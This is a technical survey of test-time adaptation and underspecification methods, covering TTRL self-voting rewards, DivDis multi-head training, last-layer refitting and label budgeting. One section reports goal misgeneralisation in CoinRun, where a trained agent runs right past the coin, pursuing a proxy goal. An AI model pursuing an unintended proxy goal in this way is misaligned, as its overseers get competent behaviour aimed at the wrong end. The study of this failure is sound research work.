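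Lin and colleagues track how often the majority answer to a question changes from one step to the next. While it keeps changing, they shrink its reward and give a small reward to any other answer with at least a quarter of the votes. If the votes on a contested question later settle on one answer, their method skips many of the updates for that question. Averaged over four benchmarks, accuracy rose from 24.1% with TTRL to 29.2% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and from 57.6% to 59.7% for Qwen3-4B. The method needs no reference answers, but it has to process each question many times to build up a history, so it suits a fixed set of test questions but can't be used on a stream in which each question appears once.

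Several other methods work within the same access. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) accepts a majority answer only under strict conditions, and labels some of the other answers as wrong to steer the model away from them. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises majority voting because reducing dozens of answers to a single winner discards right answers that are in the minority. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) uses the model's confidence in each token it wrote, which requires access to the model's probabilities as well as its text. All this information comes from the model whose errors are in question, so it helps only if it differs between right and wrong answers.

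Checking answers with a tool brings in outside evidence. In the method of Liao and colleagues, a second language model turns each solution into a short Python program and runs it. If the program's result matches the solution's answer, that solution counts as, for example, five votes instead of one. Suppose 10 solutions give the same wrong answer and none passes the check, while 5 give the right answer and 3 of those pass. The right answer then wins by $2 + 3 \times 5 = 17$ votes to 10.

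Giving extra votes to answers verified by a program beat TTRL in all 15 combinations of five models and three benchmarks, usually by 1 to 5 points. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, for example, reached 20.8% on AIME, compared with 15.8% under TTRL. Part of that gain came from using a separate coding model for the checks, because Qwen reached only 16.7% when it checked its own solutions. The checks were right only about 73% of the time, and discarding every unverified answer worked less well. With a very small checking model, which often copied the proposed answer into its program, average accuracy was 14.3%, below plain TTRL's 15.7%.

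The clearest result comes from logic puzzles about two characters, each of whom either always lies or always tells the truth. TTRL lowered accuracy from 52.1% to 48.6%, while checking solutions with a logic solver raised it to 78.5%. A solver can settle such a puzzle completely, so using one is close to having the answer key. A program can also check a sum by recomputing it, but checking a diagnosis made from a patch of tissue would require another test or a pathologist.

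### Sharpening, formatting and memorised questions

Critics argue that TTRL teaches a model nothing new and only makes its existing preferences stronger. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, give this argument a mathematical form. Let $p$ be the probability of the majority answer, and let $\beta$ be the strength of a penalty for moving away from the current model. If one round of training reached its optimum, the new probability would be

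$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}.$$

With $\beta = 1$, the majority answer's probability rises from 40% to 64%, then 83%, then 93% over three updates. Real updates are smaller, but as long as the majority answer stays the same and its probability keeps rising, that probability tends to 1. The model would then give its initial majority answer every time, whether or not it was right.

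They also trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 MATH-500 problems, one at a time, with a reward for confidence. Training changed whether the model's most probable answer was correct on only 3 of them. On the other 22, it increased the model's confidence in the answer it already gave.

The main reply is that training on one question can change the model's answers to others. The theorem treats each question separately and assumes that its majority answer never changes, but in practice all questions share one set of parameters. Zuo and colleagues saw the accuracy of the vote rise during training, which pure sharpening can't explain. In experiments by He and colleagues, the model was trained on six problems where the reward mostly favoured wrong answers, and in each case it began to solve two other problems it had previously got wrong. However, those two were already within reach, since both were among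 the three problems that had changed in the first experiment, and both had gone from wrong to right.

Carry-over doesn't prevent eventual decline. On a set of about 17,000 problems, He and colleagues found that majority-vote training at first matched training with true answers, but accuracy later fell while agreement kept rising. Even the most stable settings led to collapse after about 1,000 steps. Small test sets aren't always safe either, although He and colleagues argue that they are safe because training on them changes the model only locally. Two of the TTRL runs that collapsed in Wang's experiments used AIME 2025, which has 30 questions, though both models had started below 1% accuracy.

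Some of the largest gains may come from models learning to finish their solutions and state their answers properly. Before TTRL, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems but 36.3% of those at the middle level. Its solutions to the easiest problems averaged about 2,300 tokens, with a limit of 3,072, so many probably ran out of space or never stated an answer properly. After TTRL, they averaged about 620 tokens, and the model solved 71.2% of these problems. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B is a base model, which has not been trained to follow instructions. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the instruction-tuned version scored 73.2% on MATH-500 without adaptation, about the same as the base model after TTRL. TTRL raised the instruction-tuned version's score to 77.9%, a gain of 4.7 points, compared with 40 for the base model.

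Contamination can also explain gains, because a model that saw the benchmark questions during pre-training may need only a little further training to recall the answers. Wu and colleagues reported in 2025 that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, could often reproduce the rest word for word. Shao and colleagues found in the same year that even random rewards raised this model's MATH-500 accuracy by about 21 points, compared with about 29 for correct rewards. Other model families did not show this effect. A gain on MATH-500 with a Qwen model is therefore weak evidence that the vote supplied useful information.

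Contamination is unlikely to explain all of the gains. Llama 3.1-8B gained 15 points on MATH-500. The AIME 2025 questions appeared after Qwen2.5 was released, yet TTRL raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy on them from about 6% to 17.4% in Wang's experiments and to 15.6% in Lin and colleagues'. That is only about three more correct answers, but two groups found the improvement independently.

Sharpening can still help users who need right answers, for example by raising how often a model solves a problem from 60% to 95%, even if the model learns no new mathematics. But the same process can reduce its success rate on another problem from 40% to 5%.

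### Similar texts, solved examples and mutual consistency

Language models can also adapt at test time without voting on their own answers. In *Test-Time Training on Nearest Neighbors for Large Language Models* (2023), Hardt and Sun search a large text collection for passages similar to the test input, then train the model to predict them. About 20 passages with one update each were enough to improve text prediction on more than 20 kinds of text. The training targets are real text, so the model doesn't reinforce its own mistakes. The user needs a collection that contains relevant passages and must check that it doesn't contain the test itself.

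Some tasks come with a few solved examples. Each visual puzzle in ARC shows a few pairs of coloured grids before and after an unknown transformation, and asks for the result on a new grid. Akyürek and colleagues (2024) build a small training set for each puzzle by treating one solved pair at a time as the question and the others as examples, and by rotating and reflecting the grids. They train a small set of extra parameters on it and use them only for that puzzle. With this method, an 8-billion-parameter model solved 53% of the public validation puzzles, up to six times as many as the same kind of model without the extra training. The method has much more information than TTRL, because the solved pairs are labels from the exact task being tested.

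A third approach labels a whole set of questions at once. Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, look for the labels $y_1, \dots, y_n$ that maximise

$$a \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P\big(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all the other labelled questions}\big) - (\text{number of contradictions}),$$

where $P$ comes from the language model and $a$ sets the balance between the two terms. The first term is high when each label is easy to predict from the rest. The second counts logical conflicts, such as marking two different answers to the same sum as correct. Without it, giving every question the same label could score well. The search starts with a few random labels, then repeatedly adds or changes one, keeping most changes that improve the total.

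On three tasks, including judging whether solutions to school mathematics problems were correct, training on these labels worked about as well as training on the reference labels. The other questions provide context, so the method can label a question that the model would answer inconsistently in isolation. But many sets of labels can be consistent, and the search favours the one that fits the concepts the model already uses. When Wen and colleagues made the right label depend on an arbitrary preference for poems that mention the sun, the method did no better than chance.

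## What if several rules fit the training data but disagree on the test inputs?

The methods described so far return one label for each input, even when the training data support several. Suppose every cow in a set of training photographs stands on grass and every camel stands on sand. A classifier that recognises the animals labels all the photographs correctly, and so does one that uses only the ground. Researchers call a problem underspecified when several rules fit the training data but disagree on test inputs. The two-worlds argument implies that unlabelled photographs of cows on sand can't establish which rule is right, but they do reveal that there are two to choose between. If a learner has found both rules, a person can label one such photograph to help choose between them.

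Ordinary training usually hides the ambiguity. Neural networks tend to learn whichever useful feature is easiest, which here is probably the colour of the ground. Training several networks from different random starting points doesn't help much, because they tend to learn the same feature.

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, describe the candidate rules as a set,

$$F^{\varepsilon} = \{f \in F : \text{expected loss of } f \text{ on the training distribution} \le \varepsilon\}.$$

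More training data can't narrow down the set of rules that fit, because they all do well on the training distribution. The set is also far too large to search. Lee and colleagues therefore treat two rules as the same if they give the same label to every unlabelled test input, which leaves only the differences that affect the test labels.

### Training two heads and choosing one

Their method, DivDis, trains a network with shared layers and several final layers, or heads, each of which makes its own prediction. Most of the experiments use two heads. Training minimises

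$$\sum_i L_{tr}(h_i) + \lambda_1 \sum_{i \neq j} I(h_i, h_j) + \lambda_2 \sum_i D_{KL}(p_i \,\|\, p).$$

The first term is the ordinary loss of each head $h_i$ on the labelled training examples. The second is the mutual information between two heads' predictions on the unlabelled test inputs,

$$I(h_i, h_j) = \sum_{a,b} p_{ij}(a,b)\,\log\frac{p_{ij}(a,b)}{p_i(a)\,p_j(b)},$$

where $p_{ij}(a,b)$ is how often head $i$ predicts class $a$ while head $j$ predicts class $b$, and $p_i(a)$ is how often head $i$ predicts $a$ overall. It is zero when the two predictions are statistically independent, so that knowing one provides no information about the other.

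A head that labelled every test photograph a cow would be independent of any other head, so the second term alone could produce a useless head. The third term prevents this by growing as a head's class frequencies $p_i$ move away from frequencies $p$ that the user considers plausible, such as those of the training data.

After training, DivDis ranks the test inputs by how much the heads' predictions differ, $\sum_{i \neq j} |h_i(x) - h_j(x)|$. A person labels the top-ranked inputs, and the method keeps the head that gets the most of them right. If one of two heads is always right, labelling one input on which they disagree is enough to identify that head.

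Labels for randomly chosen test inputs also work, but many of them go to inputs on which the heads agree. For this case, Lee and colleagues prove that

$$m = \frac{2\,(\log 2N - \log \delta)}{\Delta^2}$$

labels are enough to find the best of $N$ heads with probability at least $1 - \delta$, if its error rate is lower than the next best head's by $\Delta$. With two heads, $\Delta = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.05$, that is 36 labels, however large the network.

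A person can also choose a head without test labels, by looking at a map of the image regions each head relies on and keeping the one that relies on the animal. This works only if the person knows which feature should matter and can see it on the map. A map of regions would probably not reveal a head that relies on heavy staining, because the stain covers the whole patch.

### Why independence and not opposition

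If training rewarded disagreement directly, a head could copy another head and reverse its answers on test photographs, provided it could recognise them, for example by the look of a different camera. The two heads would then disagree on every test photograph while both relied only on the ground. Penalising mutual information doesn't reward this, because a reversed copy is as predictable from the original as an exact copy. With two equally common classes, $I = \log 2 \approx 0.69$ in both cases.

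Independence also helps with a less obvious problem. Four rules fit the cow and camel photographs if we count only these two features:

- Say "cow" if the animal is a cow.
- Say "cow" if the ground is grass.
- Say "cow" if either is true.
- Say "cow" only if both are true.

The "either" and "both" rules disagree about every cow on sand and every camel on grass, as the animal and ground rules do, so the amount of disagreement can't distinguish between these two pairs. But if all four combinations of animal and ground are equally common in the test set, the mutual information is 0 for the animal and ground rules, 0.08 for "either" and "both", and 0.22 for any other pair. Minimising mutual information therefore favours the animal and ground rules, which each use a single feature.

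### Experiments with complete correlation

Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on data sets in which a misleading feature predicts every training label. One is based on Waterbirds, a collection of images made by pasting water birds and land birds onto photographs of water or land. They removed the training images in which the bird and background didn't match, but kept such images in the unlabelled test data. They made similar versions of CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, and of MultiNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

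The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, which is a model's accuracy on the combination of label and misleading feature it handles worst. Group DRO is a training method that concentrates on the worst group.

| Label | Misleading feature | Ordinary training | Group DRO | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water bird or land bird | Background | 7.0 | 47.1 | 82.4 |
| Mouth slightly open | Lipstick | 57.0 | 59.3 | 85.6 |
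| Attractive | Smile | 41.1 | 61.3 | 68.5 |
| Wavy hair | High cheekbones | 71.9 | 83.7 | 67.1 |
| Heavy make-up | Big lips | 23.0 | 21.7 | 73.5 |
| Relation between two sentences | Words such as "no" and "never" | 22.8 | 39.8 | 71.5 |

Group DRO had little chance here because the training data contain no examples from the groups it would need to concentrate on. *Agree to Disagree* (2022) proposes a related method that trains models one after another to disagree on unlabelled data. It likewise reports that earlier domain-adaptation methods couldn't improve on ordinary training under complete correlation.

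DivDis did worse than ordinary training only on wavy hair. Ordinary training averaged 87% accuracy on that task, so hair was probably the easier feature to learn, and making the heads disagree may have lowered accuracy without producing a better rule. Leaving out the term for class frequencies hurt most on heavy make-up, where it lowered worst-group accuracy from 73.5% to 67.4%.

To measure how many labels DivDis saves, Lee and colleagues gave several methods between 4 and 128 labelled test examples. DivDis did better with 4 labels than two fine-tuning methods did with 128. One of these methods added the labelled examples to the training set, and the other used them to retrain only the network's final layer. But DivDis also used the unlabelled test inputs, which neither fine-tuning method did.

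The labels helped little without suitable heads to choose from. When Lee and colleagues applied the same selection step to two separately trained networks, worst-group accuracy on the bird images was only 36.0%.

### Weaker and natural correlations

In the original Waterbirds data, 240 of the 4,795 training images break the correlation, so methods that give more weight to unusual examples can work. JTT, which trains a second time with extra weight on the examples the first model got wrong, reached a worst-group accuracy of 86.7%, compared with 85.6% for DivDis. But choosing the settings for that result required knowing the background of each validation image. With settings chosen for average accuracy, JTT dropped to 62.5% and DivDis only to 81.0%.

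On the ordinary CelebA task, DivDis reached 55.0% both with and without group information for choosing the settings, while JTT reached 81.1% with it and 40.6% without it. DivDis is therefore most useful when nobody has recorded the misleading feature, which is also when users are least likely to know that one exists.

On the tumour patches from *WILDS*, DivDis was 90.4% accurate at the new hospital, compared with 86.7% for Noisy Student, the next best method in the table. The table leaves out SwAV pre-training, which had reached 91.4% in the experiments of Sagawa and colleagues. Lee and colleagues say they used the benchmark's unlabelled validation patches, which come from the hospital used for tuning, so the heads may never have been trained on a patch from the test hospital. They don't report which features the two heads relied on, so it's unclear whether DivDis did well by separating rules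 such as colour and shape or for some other reason.

The misleading feature is clearer in a chest X-ray experiment. Many patients with a collapsed lung have a drain in their chest, so a classifier can learn to detect the drain instead of the collapse. DivDis raised the AUC from 0.717 to 0.737 for patients without a drain and lowered it from 0.904 to 0.902 for patients with one. (AUC is the probability that a classifier gives a random patient with a collapsed lung a higher score than a random patient without one.) The improvement is small, and Lee and colleagues selected the unlabelled images so that half showed a drain, which a hospital might not be able to do.

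### When the rules rarely disagree

That selection matters because DivDis works best when the misleading feature fails often. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) defines the spurious ratio $r$ of a wrong rule as the share of inputs on which it agrees with the right one. The ratio is 1 if the correlation is intact, 0.5 if it has disappeared, and 0 if the wrong rule is always wrong. With two equally common classes, and errors spread evenly between them, the mutual information between the right rule and the wrong one is

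$$I = \log 2 + r \log r + (1-r)\log(1-r).$$

This is 0 at $r = 0.5$, so DivDis's loss favours exactly the right pair of heads. At $r = 0.9$ it is 0.37, so training can lower the second term by making the heads disagree about ordinary cows on grass, which both rules label correctly. The loss on the training examples discourages this, but the two terms now conflict.

At $r = 1$, both rules label every test photograph correctly, so these photographs can't be used to tell the rules apart. This does no harm here, but cows on sand may appear later. If 1% of all photographs contain a mismatch, a sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none.

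The company Aligned AI built an image benchmark, HappyFaces, to test this problem. Each picture shows a face with the word "HAPPY" or "SAD" written on it. In the labelled pictures, smiling faces always say "HAPPY" and the others always say "SAD". The unlabelled pictures include some mismatches, and the learner must produce two classifiers, one for the expression and one for the word. If both classifiers read the word, one would be right 100% of the time and the other 50%, so a learner can average 75% without separating the expression from the word.

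Aligned AI reported an average of 92.5% for its own method when 10% of the unlabelled pictures were mismatched. It found that DivDis worked best when around 50% were mismatched, as expected from the formula.

One objection was that the benchmark tests clustering more than robustness to distribution shift. A learner could sort the unlabelled pictures into four groups, recognise two of them from the labelled data, and build the two classifiers by labelling the other two groups in opposite ways. Another objection was that a participant could crop out the word or the face. This would count as cheating on the benchmark, but a company building a real product should use such knowledge of its data. Aligned AI replied that it intended the task as a toy model of a monitoring tool, which would detect when features that used to occur together stop doing so in use, and would assist engineers who know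 the subject.

### An agent that runs past the coin

Aligned AI was interested in such problems because of goal misgeneralisation, in which a trained agent remains competent in a new environment but pursues the wrong goal. More precisely, a different reward $R'$ leads to the same behaviour as the true reward $R$ in the training environments, and the agent follows $R'$ in environments where the two lead to different behaviour.

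*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) studied this in a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of each level and receives a reward for reaching a coin while avoiding monsters and lava. During training, the coin was always at the far right, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. In the test levels, the coin could be anywhere.

Their method, ACE, extends the idea of several hypotheses from labels to rewards:

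1. Train an agent in the ordinary levels and keep examples of situations with and without a reward.
2. Play the first 50 steps of 50 test levels, moving mostly right, and record the images without any rewards.
3. Compare the two sets of images and produce two candidate reward functions.
4. Show a person one typical high-scoring image for each candidate, and ask which one shows success.
5. Train the agent for another 100,000 steps in the test levels, using the chosen candidate as the reward.

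A "prudent" version skips the question in step 4 and maximises the average of the two candidates. Armstrong and colleagues tested the agents on 50,000 levels.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin (%) |
|---|---|
| Random choice among moves to the right | 55.5 |
| Ordinary trained agent | 59.1 |
| ACE, average of both candidates | 65.4 |
| ACE, after a person's choice | 71.7 |

The ordinary agent often collected the coin only because the coin was in its path. In one level, it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it, while the ACE agent went back for the coin.

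Armstrong and colleagues describe the result as a more than four-fold improvement because they compare margins over the random agent, which were 16.2 points for ACE and 3.6 for the ordinary agent. ACE's success rate was 12.6 points higher than the ordinary agent's, and ACE still missed the coin 28% of the time. The paper doesn't report how often an agent trained with the true reward and randomly placed coins would succeed, so we can't tell how many of the remaining failures come from the wrong goal and how many from a lack of skill.

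The paper's title claims to have solved goal misgeneralisation, and its abstract says that the method uses no new reward information in the new environment. The prudent agent uses none, but the person's choice in step 4 is information about the reward, and it added about six points. The extra training probably explains little of the gain by itself, since it took only 100,000 steps, compared with 200 million in the original training. The larger doubt is how far the method generalises, because Armstrong and colleagues tested one game with one known ambiguity, and ACE is proprietary, so other researchers can't check how it finds its two candidates.

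### Keeping several hypotheses during test-time adaptation

Underspecification can also arise during adaptation. In *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran DeYO, an entropy-based method related to TENT, five times on the same blurred photographs with different random seeds. The final entropy was almost the same each time, between 0.241 and 0.249, but accuracy ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%. The run with the lowest entropy had an accuracy of only 34.6%.

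With two classes, the entropy of a prediction $p$ equals that of $1 - p$, so two models that are equally confident on every input have the same entropy even if they give opposite labels on some inputs. Their error rates differ unless each model is right on exactly half of the inputs where they disagree.

Shamsi and colleagues keep $K = 3$ copies of the network's normalisation scales and offsets, while all copies share the other parameters. Their most successful version overall minimises

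$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_i H(\theta_i) + \frac{\lambda}{K(K-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} g_i \cdot g_j,$$

where $H(\theta_i)$ is the entropy loss of copy $i$ and $g_i$ is its gradient with respect to the input image. The second term discourages the copies from responding to the same changes in the image. (The published formula has a minus sign in front of it, which would do the opposite of what the text describes and is presumably a misprint.) The method then combines the copies' predictions instead of choosing between them, so it needs no test labels.

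The table shows accuracy in per cent. The first two rows are for a vision transformer on severely corrupted ImageNet photographs. The last two rows are for data in which a misleading feature accompanies the label.

| Test data | DeYO, one copy | Three copies, no separation term | Three copies with the term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted photographs, one at a time | 60.6 | 62.2 | 63.1 |
| All corruptions mixed together | 57.1 | 60.6 | 61.4 |
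| Waterbirds | 86.5 | 87.9 | 89.2 |
| ColoredMNIST (coloured digits) | 76.9 | 79.2 | 81.3 |

Just keeping three copies provided more than half of the gain in all four rows, so much of the benefit may come from averaging out unlucky runs. With a ResNet-50 on mixed corruptions, the method reached 34.4%, while SAR reached 38.1% with a single copy. The method is also slower, taking 351 seconds to process 50,000 images, compared with 134 for DeYO.

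Combining predictions works well when the copies make different mistakes. If the copies have instead learned two conflicting rules, the combined prediction follows the rule with more copies or more confident copies, but neither the number of copies nor their confidence indicates that the rule is right.

### When none of the heads is right

DivDis assumes that one of its heads has learned the right rule, or something close to it. Lee and colleagues tested this with collages of four small pictures: a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing, and a photograph of an object. During training, each of the four pictures predicted the label. Lee and colleagues then used collages in which the pictures were no longer correlated, and measured how often the best head's predictions matched each picture. Random guessing would match half the time.

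| Picture that determines the label | Two heads (%) | Four heads (%) | Trained on that picture's true labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digit | 98.1 | 99.4 | 99.7 |
| House number | 66.5 | 75.1 | 89.7 |
| Clothing | 62.5 | 66.1 | 77.4 |
| Photograph | 51.5 | 53.4 | 68.7 |

Even with one head for each picture, no head learned to classify the photograph much better than chance. A user whose labels depended on the photograph could choose the best of the four heads and still have a nearly useless classifier. In practice, the user also wouldn't know that four was the right number of heads.

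The number of possible rules grows much faster than the number of features. If $k$ two-valued features always agree in training, the training data determine the label for only two of their $2^k$ combinations. The others can each have either label, which leaves $2^{2^k - 2}$ possible rules, or 4 for two features and 16,384 for four. Preferring independent heads leaves a manageable number, but it can exclude the right rule. If a disease is present only when two signs occur together, a head that follows only one of the signs will be wrong.

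A few labels can reveal that no head is right if they cover different kinds of disagreement. Suppose the true rule is to label a photograph "cow" if it shows either a cow or grass. The label for a cow on sand then supports the animal head, while the label for a camel on grass supports the ground head. A learner that gets both labels can detect that neither head is right, but a learner that gets only one will choose a wrong head and have no evidence against it. Labelling only the inputs on which the heads disagree also can't reveal inputs on which they all make the same mistake.

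## How much do a few labelled test examples add?

Suppose the pathologist at the new hospital has time to label 100 patches. The hospital could use them to retrain the classifier, to choose between an adapted and an unadapted model, or to measure the finished model's accuracy. These uses need different numbers of labels, and often labels for different patches. They also compete for labels, because a model tends to look more accurate than it is on patches used to train or select it.

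### When training examples can replace test labels

Test labels help retraining more when the training examples reveal less about the best rule for the test distribution. Kpotufe and Martinet (2018), in *Marginal Singularity, and the Benefits of Labels in Covariate-Shift*, study this for covariate shift by measuring how quickly training inputs thin out around typical test inputs as the neighbourhood shrinks. If training inputs are common wherever test inputs are, a hospital needs about as many test labels as it has training examples before the labels improve much on training data alone. If the new stain produces shades that no training patch has, even a few test labels can help more than a huge training set. These results hold even for a learner that knows both input distributions exactly, so extra unlabelled patches don't make the error fall at a faster rate.

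Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020), in *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning*, studied a learner that picks from a fixed set of rules, mostly assuming that the best rule for the training distribution is also best for the test distribution. A rule's excess error is the amount by which its error rate exceeds the best rule's. They describe the shift by the smallest exponent $\rho$ for which every rule satisfies

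$$(\text{excess test error})^{\rho} \le C \times \text{excess training error}.$$

With $C = 1$ and $\rho = 2$, a rule that is 1 percentage point worse than the best one in training can be 10 points worse on test inputs, since $0.1^2 = 0.01$. If labels are equally noisy in both distributions, the lowest excess test error that a learner can guarantee is roughly

$$\left(n_{tr}^{1/\rho} + n_{te}\right)^{-1/(2-\beta)},$$

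leaving out constants, logarithms and the complexity of the set of rules. Here $n_{tr}$ and $n_{te}$ are the numbers of labelled training and test examples, and $\beta$ runs from 0 to 1, with higher values for less noisy labels.

The training set is therefore worth about $n_{tr}^{1/\rho}$ test labels. For 10,000 training examples, that is 10,000 labels if $\rho = 1$, 100 if $\rho = 2$ and 10 if $\rho = 4$. With $\rho = 2$, labelling 100 test patches would help about as much as collecting another 30,000 training patches.

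No finite $\rho$ works for the colour rule and the shape rule, because the wrong one fails on 30% of test patches but makes no errors on the training data. The formula then treats the whole training set as worth one test label, which is far too pessimistic here. The training set has already excluded every other rule, and ten random test labels have a 97% chance of including a dark, round patch that decides between these two. *Help Me Help You* (2024) distinguishes a weak regime, in which one of the two samples determines the best rate, from a strong regime, in which the samples provide complementary information and combining them gives a much faster rate. A misleading feature that training data can't rule out seems a natural case of the strong regime.

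### Refitting the last layer

A neural network has far too many parameters to fit with 100 labels, so a common solution is to keep its features fixed and refit only the last layer. This can work if the network has learned the right features but gives too much weight to misleading ones.

*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte et al., 2025) investigates why refitting often improves accuracy on the group a model classifies least accurately, such as water birds on land. The experiments varied the ratio of rare to common groups from 0.05 to 1, both in the training data and in the held-out labelled data used for refitting. Refitting clearly outperformed ordinary training on both sets of data only when the held-out data were better balanced. Most of the benefit came from the composition of the labelled set, and the refitting step added little.

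The experiments used held-out data from standard benchmarks rather than labels from a new hospital, but the result suggests that test labels should help when the test data contain more examples that break a correlation in the training data. Among 100 random images from the original Waterbirds training data, about five show a bird on the wrong background. If bird and background are no longer linked in the test distribution, about 50 of 100 random test images do.

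The features must also remain useful after the shift. In *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Self-supervised Vision Backbones Survives Distribution Shift in Radar Micro-Doppler*, Chelouche, Dobias and colleagues (2026) used radar to recognise activities such as walking and sitting down. They started with DINOv3, an image network pretrained without labels, and used labelled radar data to prepare its features in different ways. They then refitted a linear last layer on ten labelled test examples per activity, or 50 to 90 in total. The table gives accuracy in per cent on people who contributed none of those examples.

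| Training of the features on the first radar data | Older people | Movement across the beam | Different radar, people and rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.7 | 38.2 | 63.9 |
| All parameters | 82.1 | 81.4 | 30.9 |
| A small added set, 3% of the total | 77.5 | 83.6 | 66.9 |

Without test labels, the paper's best method reached 47.2% accuracy on movement across the beam, after training on movement towards and away from the radar. On the different radar, no method without test labels beat always guessing the most common activity, which gave 29.4%. A few dozen labels therefore made a large difference, but only with suitable features. Training all the parameters gave the best accuracy on the original data, 94.0% compared with 92.8% for training only the small set of added parameters, but the worst on the different radar. A user who chose features by accuracy on the training distribution would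 have picked the wrong ones for that shift.

These figures are averages over many random choices of which examples to label, but a real user makes only one such choice. *FiSeR* (2026) reports how much that choice can matter for detectors of AI-generated images. When the classifier was refitted on a few labelled images from a new source, all the methods improved as the number of labels grew from 5-shot to 20-shot (a "shot" is usually one labelled example per class). But at 5-shot, one older detector, CNNDetection, had an average AUC of 69.5% with a standard deviation of 26.5 points, so it could be nearly perfect or no better than guessing, depending on which images were labelled.

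### Choosing which inputs to label

Labelling test patches at random wastes labels if the training data already cover many of those patches. Kpotufe and Martinet extend a method by Berlind and Urner that uses each test input's nearest neighbours in the combined training and test data to decide whether to request a label. With $k = 5$, for example, the learner requests a label for a test patch if fewer than five of its ten nearest neighbours (counting the patch itself) have labels or are already on the list for labelling. It then classifies new patches by a vote among labelled neighbours. Kpotufe and Martinet's version applies this check for many values of $k$ at once. It achieves nearly the best possible rate without knowing how severe the shift is, and it probably requests no labels if the training set is large enough.

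The guarantee holds only under covariate shift. The method doesn't request a label for a patch surrounded by labelled training patches, even if the same appearance now goes with a different diagnosis. A hospital that suspects concept shift should therefore also label a random sample of ordinary-looking patches.

Hanneke and Kpotufe consider whether to buy test labels at all. Their procedure buys training and test examples in increasingly expensive batches. It stops if the test labels are sufficient on their own, or if all the rules that fit the training examples about equally well agree on nearly all of a large unlabelled test sample. In the second case, using more labels to choose among those rules would hardly change the predictions on the test data. The total cost is close to that of buying only training examples or only test labels, whichever is cheaper. This again assumes that the best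 rule for the training distribution is also best for the test distribution, because otherwise the rules could all agree and be wrong.

Both procedures are theoretical, and neither comes with an experiment on a large neural network.

### Using labels to filter updates

Labels can also determine which inputs an adaptation method learns from. Mao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When Normal-Only Updates Are Not Enough*, tested this on anomaly detectors for readings from water plants, servers, spacecraft and other systems. Each detector was a network trained to reproduce normal readings, so a large reproduction error suggested an anomaly. Normal readings change over time, so the detector has to learn the new ones without also learning to reproduce anomalies.

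In the practical version, the detector trained only on incoming readings whose error was below a threshold fixed in advance. In the comparison version, it used the true labels to train on every normal reading and no anomalies. The rest of the procedure was the same. Mao and colleagues ran both versions on nine groups of data sets with four optimiser settings and five random seeds, for a total of 180 combinations. They counted a result as a clear gain if the area under the precision–recall curve, a standard score for ranking anomalies above normal readings, was more than half a percentage point higher than the unadapted model's.

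Both versions gained in 27 combinations, only the version with true labels gained in 63, and neither gained in the other 90. The average effect of adapting with true labels ranged from a gain of 44.7 points on one water data set to a loss of 8.8 points on Daphnet, which records the movements of people with Parkinson's disease.

The training objective is a more likely cause of the 90 failures than bad selection, which can't explain them because the labels kept every known anomaly out of the updates. In all 180 combinations, the updates reduced the reproduction error on the normal readings they used, but in 75 the detector ranked anomalies worse than before adaptation. A network that gets better at reproducing normal readings may also get better at reproducing anomalies, which can shrink the gap between the two errors.

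Even where labels helped, removing anomalies may not have been the main reason. In a smaller test with 45 combinations and a different adaptation method, updating on every window of normal readings produced 18 gains that the practical version missed, whereas removing anomalous windows from the method's own selection produced only one such gain. Most of the benefit in that test apparently came from normal readings that the method had skipped, perhaps because they had changed enough to look anomalous.

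The proportions are uncertain because there were only nine groups of data sets. The 95% interval for the share of combinations in which neither version gained runs from 19% to 81%. The comparison also required a label for every reading in the stream. Someone with even a few labelled anomalies could train the detector to rank them above normal readings, which filtering the updates doesn't do.

### Choosing between two models

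Suppose an adapted and an unadapted classifier disagree on 10 of every 100 patches from the new hospital. If the adapted one is right on 6 of those 10 and the unadapted one is right on the other 4, adaptation has raised accuracy by 2 percentage points.

Score each patch $+1$ if only the adapted classifier is right, $-1$ if only the unadapted one is right, and 0 if they agree. The average score is 0.02 and its variance is $0.10 - 0.02^2 = 0.0996$. For a gain of 2 points to reach the edge of a 95% confidence interval, the sample size $n$ must satisfy

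$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.0996}{n}} = 0.02, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n \approx 960.$$

But the hospital can run both classifiers on 960 unlabelled patches and ask the pathologist to label only the 96 or so on which the classifiers disagree. The other patches don't need labels because they score 0 whatever their true labels are.

If the adapted classifier is right on a share $q$ of the disagreements, the number of labels needed is about $3.84/(2q-1)^2$, which is 96 for $q = 0.6$, 24 for $q = 0.7$ and 2,400 for $q = 0.52$. How often the classifiers disagree affects only the number of unlabelled patches needed. With $q = 0.6$, if they disagreed on 1% of patches instead of 10%, the hospital would need to run both classifiers on about 9,600 patches but would still need only 96 labels.

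These numbers are minimums. With 960 patches, random variation would keep the result from reaching significance about half the time. For an 80% chance of detecting the gain, the hospital needs about 1,950 patches and 195 labels. In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, a single label could be enough to choose between two heads, but only because one head was always right.

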